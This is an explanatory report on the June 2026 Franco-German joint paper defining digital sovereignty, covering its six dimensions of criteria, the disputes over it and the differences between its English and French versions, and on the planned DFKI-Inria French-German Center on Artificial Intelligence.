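# The Franco-German AI research center and joint definition of digital sovereignty, June 2026

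## What France and Germany announced in Paris in June 2026

Digital sovereignty is the ability to develop, use and control digital technology independently and to keep the final decision over one's own affairs. The term has become common in European politics because governments, hospitals and companies across the European Union rely on foreign, mostly American, software, cloud services and artificial intelligence for much of their daily work. In June 2026 France and Germany, the EU's two largest economies, made two announcements on the subject in Paris. On 17 June their digital ministers published a common definition, the "Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty" (the joint paper). On 18 June the German research institute DFKI and the French research institute Inria signed an agreement to set up a French-German Center on Artificial Intelligence (the Center).

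Both events took place at VivaTech, a technology fair that ran from 17 to 20 June. In *VivaTech 2026* (2026), the French export agency Business France expected nearly 180,000 visitors at this tenth edition, which featured Germany. On 12 June, five days before the fair opened, the US Commerce Department had required a license before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the newest models of the American developer Anthropic. It withdrew the order on 30 June. AFP's preview of the fair, *Sovereignty fears to dog AI enthusiasm at France's Vivatech* (2026), said Washington had pushed dependence on foreign technology to the top of the agenda. Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026) tied the Franco-German message directly to the US order.

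### Separate acts by separate bodies

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's minister for digital transformation and government modernisation, and Anne Le Hénanff, France's minister for AI and digital affairs, released their ministries' joint paper on the fair's opening day. The German ministry (BMDS) explained in its press release, *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026), that the definition was meant primarily for the European Commission and the EU member states. The two governments wanted to influence the Tech Sovereignty Package, a set of proposals on technological dependence that the Commission had just presented. The paper contains a definition and six groups of criteria, from legal enforcement to the resilience of infrastructure. It has no legal force and leaves out defence and national security.

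The two governments also relaunched the Franco-German Forum for the Future, a platform for talks between French and German companies and other private actors. Its first tasks are to produce a joint catalogue of sovereign digital products and a common framework for assessing Europe's critical digital dependencies. Le Hénanff said the first uses of a partnership between SAP, the German business-software company, and Mistral AI, the French model developer, showed that European AI can meet the needs of administrations and companies. Le Hénanff named no customers and gave no results in the press release.

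On 18 June, the research institutes DFKI and Inria signed an agreement to create the Center in the presence of Dorothee Bär, the German minister for research, technology and space, and Philippe Baptiste, the French minister for higher education, research and space. DFKI's *Milestone for Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a permanent binational body for joint research and its transfer to industry. The partners planned to start setting up offices in July 2026 and to launch the first programs late in the year. *Deutschland und Frankreich planen gemeinsames KI-Zentrum* (2026), from the German public radio station Deutschlandfunk, also reports that the institutes would build up the Center by the end of the year.

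The Center and the joint paper are separate initiatives, although they shared a stage and a vocabulary. Different ministries backed them, different people did the work, and either could fail without ending the other. The joint paper contains no reference to the Center, and DFKI announced the Center without referring to the joint paper. A month later, on 17 July, the two governments met in Augustusburg in Saxony, and the conclusions of the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) still listed the DFKI–Inria work under innovation and technologies and the common position on sovereignty under digital policy.

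### Five terms

A *critical dependency* is reliance on a foreign supplier whose loss would seriously harm a state, an administration or a company. *Sovereignty Summit*, from the German technology news service Heise, reports that President Emmanuel Macron had an example in Berlin on 18 November 2025. An outage that day at Cloudflare, an American company that handles traffic for many websites, took down otherwise unrelated sites at the same time.

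*Lock-in* is a customer's inability to change supplier at reasonable cost and within a reasonable time. An office that has kept its letters, templates and spreadsheets in Microsoft's programs for twenty years can buy a rival product, but it usually stays with Microsoft because switching would mean converting the files and retraining the staff.

An *extraterritorial law* binds companies or people outside the country that made it. For example, if a Munich law firm rents storage from an American company in a Frankfurt data center, a US authority may be able to order the company to hand over the firm's files, even though they never leave Germany. Chancellor Friedrich Merz addressed this sort of worry when he told companies to consider who holds the "master key" to the digital products they buy.

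A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A programmer in Lyon who paid for Fable 5 in early June 2026 was using one over the internet, on machines the programmer did not control. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) anyone can download and run on their own machines. A downloaded copy still works if the developer withdraws the model, just as a film saved on a laptop still plays after a streaming service removes it. A model can be both, though the strongest models at present are not open-weight.

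### DFKI and Inria

DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, is a non-profit public-private partnership founded in 1988 and organized as a limited company. According to its *Company Profile*, the federal government, four German states, several universities and a number of companies have seats on its supervisory board, and about 960 staff and 600 graduate students work on more than 560 projects. Most of that work is applied and aims at prototypes and software that industry can use. DFKI's annual accounts, *Jahresabschluss 2025*, report a total output (a German accounting measure of sales adjusted for the change in unfinished projects) of €93.8 million, down from €96.2 million the year before. Staff cost €72.1 million. The surplus for the year was under €50,000, though DFKI held about €29 million in retained earnings from earlier years. Its entry in the German parliament's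 lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), ranks public grants first among its sources of money and business activity second.

DFKI's shareholder list is relevant to the argument over ownership. In about 2022 it included Google, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA, alongside German companies such as BMW, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. The list may have changed, but DFKI's current profile still mentions international high-tech companies on the supervisory board, without naming them. A minority holding doesn't give any of these companies control of the institute's research, but it shows how hard it is to find a large European AI organization with no American connection.

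Inria, by contrast, is France's national institute for research in digital science and technology. According to its annual report, in 2024 it had a workforce of 3,013 full-time equivalents and an income of €323.2 million, of which 63 percent was a direct state subsidy. Another €100 million came from project grants, and €11 million came from research contracts with public and private partners. More than 3,800 scientists work in its 300 project teams, which is more people than Inria employs, presumably because it shares most of the teams with universities. Its best-known product is probably scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library used by programmers worldwide, which Inria has helped develop since 2007.

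Inria is roughly three times the size of DFKI in both funding and staff. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different years and follow different accounting rules, and because Inria works on all of computer science, including robotics, cryptography and quantum computing.

The institutes have had a formal partnership since 2020, with mixed teams working on joint projects. DFKI's *Working Together for Applied AI* describes the two projects they brought to VivaTech, one on machine translation between spoken and sign languages and the other on brain-computer interfaces that work outside the laboratory. Seven months before the signing, the program of a November 2025 conference, Adopt AI's *Inria x DFKI* (2025), advertised a conversation between the two about creating a binational AI research "powerhouse".

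### From Aachen to the task force

The joint paper also has a longer political history than that week's news suggested. Its general framework is the 2019 Treaty of Aachen, in which France and Germany committed to closer cooperation and integration. The two cabinets meet regularly as a joint council of ministers, and digital sovereignty became a major subject at the council in Toulon on 29 August 2025.

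Earlier in the week of the Toulon meeting, President Donald Trump had threatened tariffs, and export restrictions on American chips, against jurisdictions that regulate or tax digital services. According to Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference*, Merz answered that Europeans would not accept threats, and Macron conceded that Europe was dependent in cloud technologies. The two governments adopted an economic agenda with digital sovereignty as one of its eight fields. *France and Germany unite on digital sovereignty, AI, quantum and cloud technologies*, a summary by the civil-society project CADE, mentions a practical item in the agenda, a plan to bring the two states' own office software, La Suite numérique in France and OpenDesk in Germany, closer together. The governments also called a summit on digital sovereignty for the autumn.

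That summit met in Berlin on 18 November 2025. Merz, Macron and ministers from 23 other member states attended, according to the German Federal Government's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe*. Companies pledged more than €12 billion for digital investment in Europe. Merz promised that the German administration would buy more European products and act as an "anchor customer", a large buyer that young suppliers can depend on. The federal government added that it was not aiming for self-sufficiency.

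The Berlin summit could not make law, and it mostly produced a list of things to work on. Digital Watch's *Europe ramps up bid for digital independence* lists seven areas for action, among them simpler EU digital rules, more competition in strategic markets and stricter protection for Europe's most sensitive data. France and Germany also asked for the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, to apply to cloud services. Austria brought a separate declaration for all the member states, which Table.Media's *Digital summit* (2025) describes as a way to promote domestic solutions. Blankertz (2025), in *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage*, found few surprises and thought the declaration catered both to promoters of the European economy and to those who wanted to avoid a serious confrontation with the United States.

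The decision to create a task force led to the joint paper. France and Germany reported the decision to the other governments two weeks later in a short note, the Council of the European Union's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025). The task force's members came from the German digital ministry, the Federal Chancellery and France's Directorate General for Enterprise, the department in charge of industrial policy. According to Digital Watch, they were to work out what counts as a European digital service, develop indicators of sovereignty, and shape policy tools for strategic sectors such as cloud, AI and cybersecurity.

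Seven months later the task force delivered part of its assignment, a definition of digital sovereignty with lists of criteria. The relaunched Forum took over the catalogue of products and the framework for assessing dependencies, which a buyer would find more useful.

### What people disagree about

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that Europe depends heavily on foreign technology. They disagree about what to do about it, starting with whether the nationality of a supplier's owner matters. The French and German governments leaned different ways on this in Berlin. In Heise's *European Digital Summit*, Wildberger describes a real choice between suppliers as the core of digital sovereignty, while the French economy minister, Roland Lescure, demands a European preference in public procurement and regulation. Macron wanted buyers to choose a European product wherever one existed. Heise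 reported that Merz did not reject "Buy European" clauses but would not exclude anyone who followed the rules. The joint paper accommodates both positions, since it accepts providers with a parent company in the EU and, under certain conditions, providers from a "trusted partner" country.

It is also unclear whether anyone can apply the criteria. The task force set no fixed weights and allowed strength in one dimension to make up for weakness in another, depending on the context. Two officials could therefore examine the same cloud service in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

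A third dispute concerns AI. A government can choose among suppliers only if alternatives exist, and the US order raised the question of whether Europe can build its own frontier models or will keep renting them. The answer depends on computing power, talent and a great deal of money, so neither a definition nor a research agreement settles it.

It is uncertain whether the joint definition will become binding. Wildberger wants it in future EU legislation, and in July the Franco-German Ministerial Council promised that the two countries would work together in the negotiations. The joint paper creates no duty to invest and sets no conditions for what private companies buy. Procurement officers in both countries are free to ignore it unless EU lawmakers write some of it into the Tech Sovereignty Package.

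## The joint definition of digital sovereignty

The *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) is six pages long in English and seven in French. It begins with two pages on why Europe should act, defines digital sovereignty in a single sentence on the third page, and briefly explains how to apply the definition. The remaining three pages list criteria.

The two governments give little evidence for their case for action. They see critical dependencies in every layer of technology, from semiconductors to artificial intelligence, and in every sector of the economy. They cite Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness to link digital sovereignty to macroeconomic stability, and they note that most European digital companies have fewer than 250 employees and struggle to grow. The employee figure is weak evidence because small firms outnumber large ones in almost every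 industry, in Europe and elsewhere. The text refers only to "third countries", the EU's usual term for non-members, and does not mention the United States, China or any company.

### The wording of the definition

France and Germany define digital sovereignty as the "capability and capacity" to do five things with digital technologies, hardware included: develop, provide, use, adapt and control them. Whoever holds it must be able to do this securely, independently and on its own terms. The definition can apply to "the EU, a state, an administration, or a private organisation". The aim is for that entity to act independently and have "final decision-making authority regarding its processes and activities".

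Few organisations can do everything the definition's five verbs describe. A town council in Brittany uses software every day and can adapt a program if it has the source code and a programmer on staff, but it will never develop a processor. If every organisation and state had to satisfy all five verbs, no council and hardly any state would be sovereign. The list therefore only makes sense for an economy as a whole, in which some companies develop technology, others provide it as a service, and the council keeps control of what it uses. The two governments do not say this explicitly. Because they included "develop" and "provide", a Europe that bought only foreign products would fall short of the definition, even if it chose them carefully and could always switch.

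The phrase "capability and capacity" seems to distinguish know-how from quantity. European engineers know how to train a large AI model, for instance, but have far fewer chips than their American competitors. The French version has only the word *capacité*.

The choice of who can hold digital sovereignty is contentious. In *Commentaire — Sur le Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty*, Stéfane Fermigier (2026), co-president of the French open-source software trade body CNLL, considers the inclusion of private organisations the most important conceptual point in the joint paper. He contrasts the definition with the doctrine of Cigref, an association of large French organisations that buy digital technology. Cigref holds that sovereignty is an exclusive power of the state and that no product, supplier or private company can have it. According to Fermigier, Cigref has confirmed that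 its members regard the joint paper's doctrine as irrelevant to them.

Fermigier objects that companies do most of the spending. He cites a 2025 estimate, made for Cigref itself by the consultancy Astérès, that Europe's digital dependence on North American suppliers amounts to €264 billion a year. His own members would gain if large companies bought more open-source software, but his point about spending doesn't depend on that. Cigref's position is less odd than he makes it sound, because sovereignty in constitutional law belongs to states, and many people would say that a bank able to change its cloud provider has autonomy or bargaining power rather than sovereignty. The joint paper uses the word more loosely, in a sense that would include the bank.

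The closest the definition comes to a test is "final decision-making authority", which applies to the holder's own affairs rather than to the technology. A tax office that runs on foreign software can still decide whom to audit, but not when the manufacturer stops fixing security flaws in its version or what the next version will cost. Whether the office has final authority depends on how broadly "processes and activities" is read, which the definition doesn't specify. The US order is an easier case. On 11 June a German company with access to Fable 5 could decide what to ask the model, but a day later the Commerce Department was deciding whether the company could use it at all. The stated aim is to "strengthen" the ability to act and decide, so sovereignty in this sense is a matter of degree.

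The sentences after the definition narrow it. Sovereignty should fit the risks of each application and lean towards technically and economically competitive solutions. Requirements should rest on international benchmarks. A product doesn't qualify merely by being European. The two governments also want Europeans to "retain access to state-of-the-art digital solutions". In AI that mostly meant American models in June 2026, so Europe would miss one of the paper's aims if it shut those models out.

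On 22 June, five days after the two digital ministries published their joint definition, the Franco-German Parliamentary Assembly, a joint body of members of the two national parliaments, adopted a resolution with its own definition. The Assemblée nationale's *Impulsions franco-allemandes pour le renforcement de la souveraineté numérique de l’Europe* (2026) defines digital sovereignty as Europe's ability to shape its digital transformation autonomously, on the basis of its values and in keeping with its economic and social interests. This definition attributes digital sovereignty only to Europe and contains nothing that an official could apply to a purchase. The members may have settled their wording before they saw the ministers' paper.

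### The defensive and proactive halves

France and Germany divide digital sovereignty measures into two kinds, defensive and proactive. Defensive measures protect Europe against foreign coercion, "whether through legal means or technological restrictions", and safeguard strategic assets and sensitive data. A foreign court order for files in a Frankfurt data center could count as coercion by legal means, and cutting off access to an AI model could count as a technological restriction. Proactive measures support education, research, innovation and European suppliers, so that Europeans have the option of choosing European technology.

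The two governments call these approaches complementary and give neither priority. In practice, the approaches can compete for the same money, and they work on different timescales. Encrypting a hospital's records protects patients this year but may do nothing for Europe's software industry. A grant to a chip designer might take ten years to produce results and does not protect any records in the meantime.

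### The six dimensions

The definition lists 31 criteria as bullet points under five of its six dimensions. Data protection has none, although BMDS told the press that a catalogue of criteria detailed each dimension. Most of the lists are introduced with phrases such as "for example" and "could include", so the criteria are illustrative and a service need not meet every one. The two governments call enforcement and technological capability "foundational" but attach no consequence to the label.

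Enforcement (3.1) means that governments and other users can set conditions for the technology they use and make suppliers meet them. The most disputed criterion in this section is that a provider's "top-holding company", the one at the top of its ownership chain, should have its headquarters in an EU country or, "under certain risk-based conditions", in a trusted partner state. A Munich subsidiary of an American company therefore doesn't count as European. A company with its head office in Amsterdam does, even if American investors together own most of its shares, because the criterion concerns where the top company is based, not the nationality of its shareholders. Another bullet calls for transparency about ownership percentages, including those of subcontractors, but sets no upper limit on them.

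Under the same heading, providers should disclose their economic, legal and technical dependencies on third countries, except for trade secrets. A French cloud company that rents out American chips and runs licensed American software would have to declare both, though it is unclear to whom. Other bullets cover compliance with EU law, the prosecution of cybercriminals, and legal and technical limits on extraterritorial access to data where that access is "critical to sovereignty". The EU's trade agreements take precedence over all these criteria, so a public buyer could not use the headquarters criterion to reject a bidder that has a right to compete under one of those agreements.

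Technological capability (3.2) is mostly about research and skills. Europe should have scientists who can lead in fields such as AI, microelectronics and quantum technology, and young companies should be able to find venture capital. Administrations need staff who know how to buy, build and run digital systems, and who can analyse what those systems depend on. Enough Europeans should sit on the bodies that write technical standards. The list also includes joint research, so the Center would fit here if it comes about. Users should be able to help shape the technology directly, especially through open-source software and open hardware, and their workplace representatives should take part when an employer introduces it.

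For economic value (3.3), France and Germany propose indicators of how much of a product's value arises inside the EU. An assessor might look at whether a service relies mainly on European suppliers, and whether its core development and critical support functions are in the EU. The location of the staff and the "place of operational control" may also count. These indicators can conflict with the headquarters criterion. An American company with a large engineering center in Munich could do well on them, while a Paris start-up whose programmers all work in Bangalore would do badly. The digital literacy of European citizens seems misplaced among the indicators, because it doesn't measure how much of a particular product's value Europeans created.

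In the single paragraph on data protection (3.4), the two governments call on the European Commission to set the highest standards for "the most sensitive data", with safeguards against cyberattacks and the effects of extraterritorial laws from outside the EU. They also want to make privacy-enhancing technologies mandatory for such data. These are techniques, such as advanced forms of encryption, that let people store or process information while exposing less of it. The governments do not define "the most sensitive data". They also do not choose between the two usual defences against a foreign demand for files, which are to avoid suppliers who must obey it or to encrypt the files so that the supplier can't read them.

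Substitutability (3.5) addresses lock-in. A customer should be able to change provider and technology "within reasonable time and financial expenditure". Systems should consist of modules with open interfaces, so that an office can replace its document storage without replacing its email. Customers should prepare exit plans that cover technical, economic and legal aspects. Before signing a contract, a hospital would write down in what format it would get its patient records back, what this would cost and who could take over. Suppliers should also document their code, components and interfaces in a software bill of materials. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, a customer can then check within minutes whether its systems contain that component.

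The aim under 3.5 is to avoid one-sided dependence on "states or economic actors", and the text does not limit these to foreign ones. It therefore covers a company that can't leave SAP as well as one that can't leave Microsoft. Open-source software "can and should play an important role", which Fermigier finds too weak because he wanted a requirement that suppliers could not get around. But he credits the two governments with including open source or open standards in three dimensions, which he thinks no earlier Franco-German text of this kind had done.

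Infrastructure resilience (3.6) covers data centers, computing power, networks, energy and satellites. Critical IT infrastructure should operate "under domestic control" and should in future rely primarily on solutions from EU countries. The listed points include competitive electricity prices, renewable energy and diversified supplies of components. France and Germany also want interchangeable "stacks" (complete sets of hardware and software, from the chip up to the application) in the EU and from trusted partner states.

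In September 2025, Fermigier proposed a framework with five dimensions (jurisdiction, operations, technology, economy and data) in a paper for EuroStack, an initiative for European digital technology. He argues that the task force adopted nearly the same framework and made substitutability a separate dimension. The two are closely similar, but anyone dividing up this subject would probably arrive at similar headings.

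### Criteria for products and criteria for economies

Some of the criteria describe a product or its supplier. Others describe a country or the EU as a whole, and suppliers can do little about them. The paper does not distinguish between the two kinds, so the table below separates them.

| Dimension | Applies to a product or supplier | Applies to a country or the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Headquarters of the top holding company, ownership shares, declared dependencies, compliance with EU law | Means to prosecute cybercriminals, international standards |
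| Technological capability | Users' ability to modify the product, consultation of workers | Leading science, venture capital, presence in standards bodies |
| Economic value | Share of European suppliers, location of research, staff and operational control | Citizens' digital literacy, competition among innovative companies |
| Data protection | Safeguards for the most sensitive data, once the Commission has defined them | The definition of those standards |
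| Substitutability | Modular design, open interfaces, software bill of materials, exit plan | Common European rules on interfaces |
| Infrastructure resilience | Level of security, control of operations, diversified supply of components | Data center capacity, energy prices, networks, access to satellites |

A procurement officer comparing two email services can use the middle column but not the right-hand one, because both services face the same electricity market and the same supply of venture capital. The right-hand column would help a government assess how its country is doing. The two governments evidently wanted one text for both purposes, since they describe it as guidance for lawmakers and as a voluntary reference for organisations that want to assess their own vulnerabilities. As a result, an assessor has to sort the list before using it, and two assessors may sort it differently.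 Users' ability to modify a product, for example, could be classed as a property of the product, because it depends on the license, or of the economy, because it depends on how many people have the skills.

### How the criteria combine

The rules for applying the criteria fill less than half a page. One is that requirements rise with risk, so in critical settings sovereignty requirements "need to become more relevant", either for a whole group of products or, where necessary, for single components. For example, an ambulance dispatch system would have to satisfy more of the criteria than a town library's events calendar, and perhaps its database more than its map display. France and Germany cite cost as the reason for varying the requirements and want to avoid unnecessary paperwork.

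The other rule is that strengths in one dimension can, "depending on the context", make up for deficits in others. For example, an excellent exit plan and European engineers might make up for a foreign parent company, and a European headquarters might make up for poor interfaces.

It is unclear how the two rules work together. The phrase "depending on the context" allows less room for compensation as the stakes rise, as one would expect, but doesn't require it. The paper sets no minimum in any dimension, even for the most critical uses, so a good score on local employment might offset a foreign government's ability to switch off an ambulance system. How much this matters in practice only becomes clear when someone scores a real service.

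Fermigier argues that the compensation rule allows "sovereignty washing", the practice of selling a dependent service under a sovereign label. His examples are Bleu and S3NS, French cloud companies that offer Microsoft's and Google's technology respectively. He expects them to offset their exposure to US jurisdiction with a high score for economic value in Europe. The examples fit his argument less well than he suggests, because Bleu belongs to the French companies Orange and Capgemini, and the French defence group Thales controls S3NS, so both would probably pass the headquarters criterion as well. However, both depend on American companies for software and updates, which a US order could stop. This dependence would count against them under substitutability and infrastructure resilience, but nothing prevents an assessor from letting French ownership outweigh it, so Fermigier's worry holds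 on this point.

Others welcome the same flexibility. Gaia-X, an association that develops common rules for cloud and data services in Europe, values the paper for treating ownership as only one of several dimensions of sovereignty, whose importance varies with how sensitive a use is. Gaia-X has its own framework for certifying transparency and portability, which would matter less under a definition centered on ownership. eco (2026), the German internet industry's association, also praised the criteria on the day they appeared and warned against blanket rules on country of origin. Its statement partly reflects what eco wants rather than what the criteria contain, since the headquarters criterion is a rule on country of origin, although not a blanket one.

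### What the paper disclaims

The two governments devote much of the first two pages to the paper's limits. It is "of a political nature" and has no legal force, so nobody can sue an administration for ignoring it.

The joint definition leaves out defence and national security, which the EU treaty reserves to the member states. The separation is not complete. One criterion under technological capability is sufficient expertise "particularly in the area of security and defence industrial key technologies", and another, under substitutability, mentions NATO standards. Much of the technology in question has both civilian and military customers, so a complete separation was probably impossible.

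Private companies remain free to buy what they like, so Cigref's members can accept the whole paper without changing anything. France and Germany offer companies the criteria as a "toolbox" for assessing their dependencies and monitoring their purchases. Making the criteria optional for companies fits poorly with the definition, which includes private organisations among the holders of sovereignty.

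The joint paper also obliges no member state to invest and causes no additional public spending. An administration that wants to apply the criteria to its purchases must obtain the funds through the normal budget process and respect proportionality and cost efficiency. If a sovereign office suite costs a ministry a fifth more than its current product, for example, the paper gives the ministry a reason to prefer the suite but no funds to buy it, and an auditor could cite the clause on cost efficiency against the purchase. Three pages later, the two governments write that a European ecosystem "requires strategic state investment", but they do not reconcile this with the earlier statement that the paper causes no additional spending.

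Fermigier concludes that the paper is doctrine rather than an instrument, but he expects it to have two practical effects. First, the two ministries will find it harder to ignore criteria they have signed when they make their own purchases, and he hopes that French public buyers and the German bodies that plan the state's IT will hold themselves to the same criteria. This discipline is political and lasts only as long as the ministers want it to. Second, he expects France and Germany to take a common position in the EU negotiations on the Cloud and AI Development Act, part of the Tech Sovereignty Package, provided that both governments really defend their criteria there. He thinks this will probably be the paper's most tangible political effect.

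### What the paper leaves undefined

According to the application rules, the definition rests on "different weightings" of the dimensions, but the paper gives no weights or thresholds. A customer should be able to switch within a "reasonable" time, security should be "adequate", and infrastructure should rely "primarily" on European solutions. A reasonable time might be a year for a payroll system and an hour for the software that runs a power grid, if any interruption there is acceptable at all. Such vague words are normal in a political text and leave room for sensible differences between sectors, but an official can't tell from the paper alone whether a given service meets the definition.

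The joint definition sets criteria for trusted partners, but they are not precise enough to determine which countries qualify. Trusted partners must respect human rights, democratic principles and the rule of law, and meet fundamental standards of data protection. They must also meet "our requirements for digital sovereignty", which is close to circular because those requirements include using suppliers from trusted partner states. The definition contains no list of trusted partners and no procedure for drawing one up. It also doesn't specify the "risk-based conditions" under which a buyer may accept companies from partner countries. The most important question for the European market is whether the United States qualifies, and both supporters and opponents of American suppliers can quote a sentence from the definition to support their position. Fermigier also includes "trusted partner" among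 the points that still need a precise definition.

The paper also does not specify who decides whether a country is trusted. A national ministry, the Commission or the office buying the software could make that judgment. If each office judged for itself, one in Lyon might accept a provider that another in Leipzig rejects. The new Franco-German Forum for the Future may address part of this problem, since one of its first tasks is a framework for assessing dependencies, but it has no authority to rule on disputed cases. BMDS's *Franco-German Forum for the Future* (2026) describes it as a networking platform that the two digital ministries coordinate for companies, researchers and policy officers.

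Fermigier points to another omission, the structure of public contracts. He wants administrations to split them so that European software publishers sell subscriptions and support directly, while IT service companies compete separately for installation work. He considers this the most decisive measure for the survival of European open-source companies. The joint paper mentions a toolbox for strategic public procurement but does not list the tools.

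### French and German concerns in one text

In Le Monde Informatique's *Le couple franco-allemand s'accorde sur la souveraineté numérique*, Reynald Fléchaux and Hanna Elgodjam write that the definition is worded to avoid offending either state. They read the clause on trusted partners as an important concession to the German approach. They note that Germany recently signed an agreement with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, for a €7.8 billion investment in a cloud on German soil that is isolated from the rest of the company's infrastructure.

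The text supports this reading. It refers to trusted partners or partner states nine times, and these references tend to come right after provisions that supporters of European preference would welcome. The top holding company should have its headquarters in the EU or in a partner state. Value should be created in Europe and partly in partner countries. Critical infrastructure should rely primarily on European solutions, and cooperation with partners can support this. The French government, which had asked for a European preference in Berlin the previous November, got the headquarters criterion into a document that Germany signed. Fermigier calls that a precedent, which is reasonable, since Wildberger had emphasized a real choice between suppliers.

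The AWS example also shows that the compromise leaves much undecided. Amazon is headquartered in Seattle, so its German cloud meets the headquarters criterion only if the United States counts as a trusted partner and the unspecified conditions are met. If it doesn't meet the criterion, other strengths, such as isolated operations and local staff, may compensate.

### Differences between the language versions

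The paper exists in English and French and has no clause on which version prevails. BMDS published the English text below a German press release, so German readers have the ministry's summary but no official translation. Most differences between the two versions are small, and some are surely accidents of translation, but a few change the meaning.

The English version bases sovereignty on "different weightings" and the accumulation of dimensions. The French version omits the weightings and bases the framework on "critères" (criteria) and "catégories de composantes" (categories of components). Both versions allow strengths to offset weaknesses, but only the English one indicates that some dimensions may count for more than others.

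Several recommendations in the English text are obligations in the French one. In English, reducing dependencies "should" go hand in hand with trusted partnerships, whereas in French it "doit s'accompagner" (must be accompanied) by cooperation with trusted partners. Le Monde Informatique quotes this sentence as the concession to Germany, so the concession looks larger in French than in English.

The English and French versions of the passage on infrastructure differ in three places. "Domestic control" could mean control from within the EU or from within one country, while the French "contrôle national" points to a single country. Taken literally, the French wording would not allow a French agency to store its data with a German provider, but the English would on the broader reading. The English text calls for solutions "from EU Member States", whereas the French calls for solutions "basées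 dans l'UE" (based in the EU), which might include an American company's data center in Frankfurt. The English text also foresees technology stacks "from" trusted partner states, while the French foresees building them "en partenariat avec" (in partnership with) those states. Buying a finished American product would fit the English wording but hardly the French. The French version is thus stricter on the first and third points and looser on the second, which suggests that the differences come from translation more than from a French strategy.

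The English and French versions also differ on protecting European companies. In the English version, France and Germany want protection against "security-relevant" takeovers from third countries and against extraterritorial regulation in general. In the French version, the reference to security comes at the end of the sentence and describes the regulation instead, so the text covers every takeover from a third country but only extraterritorial rules related to security. Only the English version offers support to a company worried about a foreign tax or competition law with effects in Europe.

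Elsewhere the French version is clearer. The English version uses the phrase "open source standards", which conflates two ideas. Open source software has code that anyone may read and change, while an open standard is a published specification that any product, including a proprietary one, can follow. The French version uses "standards ouverts" (open standards), which fits the stated purpose of making technologies interchangeable.

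The German press release departs further from the paper than the French translation does. BMDS summarised the headquarters criterion as the use of products from "Anbietern in der EU oder vertrauenswürdigen internationalen Partnerstaaten" (providers in the EU or in trusted partner states), which omits the top holding company and the risk-based conditions. In ordinary German, an American company's Frankfurt subsidiary is a provider in the EU, so someone who read only the release would think it qualified. The release is stronger than the paper on open source, because BMDS called for "konsequenten Einsatz" (consistent use) where the two governments had agreed only on an important role.

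## The French-German Center on Artificial Intelligence

On 18 June 2026, DFKI and Inria agreed to create a permanent organisation building on a research partnership from 2020. Most public information about the Center comes from DFKI's announcement of the signing. The announcement covers projects, companies, researchers and policy advice in about a page and contains few details that anyone could check later.

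David Lindemann, the head of Saarland's state chancellery, attended the ceremony alongside the two research ministers, as Deutschlandfunk's photograph shows. DFKI has one of its main sites in Saarbrücken, a few kilometres from the French border, and Saarland has long had a policy of building closer ties with France.

### The planned structure

The Center's core is a "Project Factory", which will develop joint research projects into prototypes and software. A publicly funded research project usually ends with papers and perhaps a demonstrator, and the team moves on when the grant runs out. The Factory would take over at that point. For instance, if a joint team had a program that translated sign language well in recorded clips, engineers could turn it into a version that a town hall could install at its front desk. DFKI has not explained who would choose the projects or pay the engineers.

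Companies from both countries will get direct access to projects so that they can develop applications for manufacturing, health and transport and bring them to market quickly. DFKI's announcement contains no terms of participation, such as whether companies would have to pay or who would own the resulting software. It also has no headquarters criterion like the joint paper's, so it is unclear whether companies with an American parent can join. Such a criterion would be awkward for DFKI, which has had American shareholders itself.

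The institutes plan exchange programs, joint summer schools and "bilateral career paths" for researchers. The career paths could be the hardest to arrange because many of Inria's researchers are civil servants, while DFKI is a limited company. Someone who moved from Paris to Saarbrücken might have to change employment status and pension scheme.

A think tank will make recommendations on AI's effects on society, improve the public's understanding of AI, and advise politicians and companies on regulation, ethics and standards. Some of that advice would concern rules for products that the Project Factory's industrial partners want to sell, so the think tank's independence will depend on who appoints and pays its staff.

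The Center is also open to other research institutes, universities and public administrations, in the two countries and beyond. The most likely to join are the German and French AI centers that met in November 2025, when seven French centers and Inria took part for the first time in the annual meeting of their German counterparts, according to DFKI's *German and French AI competence centres strengthen European AI sovereignty* (2025). The heads of DFKI and Inria are well placed to bring these centers in. DFKI's *Impetus for Franco-German AI cooperation* (2025) describes Antonio Krüger of DFKI as head of the German network's scientific committee and Bruno Sportisse of Inria as spokesman for the French AI clusters. The two men discussed a joint AI strategy on stage at VivaTech in June 2025, a year before the signing.

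### Progress by December 2026

DFKI and Inria planned to have offices at their existing sites from July 2026 and to start the first programs late in the year, but it is unclear whether they have kept to this timetable. On 17 July the Franco-German Ministerial Council in Brühl promised to extend the two institutes' joint research to other member states but did not name the Center. Silicon Saxony's *Research collaboration between Germany and France is a show of solidarity* (2026) reproduces the German research ministry's release on the meeting, where the ministers signed a Joint Research Action Plan with AI as one of its priorities. The release doesn't name the Center either.

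On 4 December, none of the eight newest items in DFKI's *Press Releases* was about the Center. They covered subjects such as cancer research, maritime robots and the food industry. This is weak evidence, because eight items may not go back far and an office can open without a press release. December also still counts as late 2026. But nearly six months after the signing, these sources gave no opening date, director or first program.

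The Center's budget, headcount, computing capacity and legal form have not been published. DFKI's announcement gives no funding amount from either research ministry. The institutes could start small with their own money. For example, one percent of their combined yearly funding, about €4 million, would pay for roughly fifty people at DFKI's average staff cost. Without a headcount, it is also unclear whether the Center will hire new researchers or give existing ones a second affiliation.

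The institutes may be counting on public supercomputers. In their agreement *Future Cooperation in AI Research, Development, and Infrastructures* (2025), the German and French research ministries (BMFTR and MESR) promised to look for ways to couple Europe's first two exascale machines, JUPITER in Jülich and Alice Recoque in France. An exascale computer performs at least a billion billion calculations a second. Neither ministry has announced a share of these machines for the Center.

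Only a legal entity can employ people, own software or apply for European grants in its own name. If the Center is just a contract between DFKI and Inria, one of the two institutes will have to do these things for it. The plan to put offices at the institutes' existing sites fits a contract somewhat better, though a new company or association could also use those sites.

### Joint research since 2020

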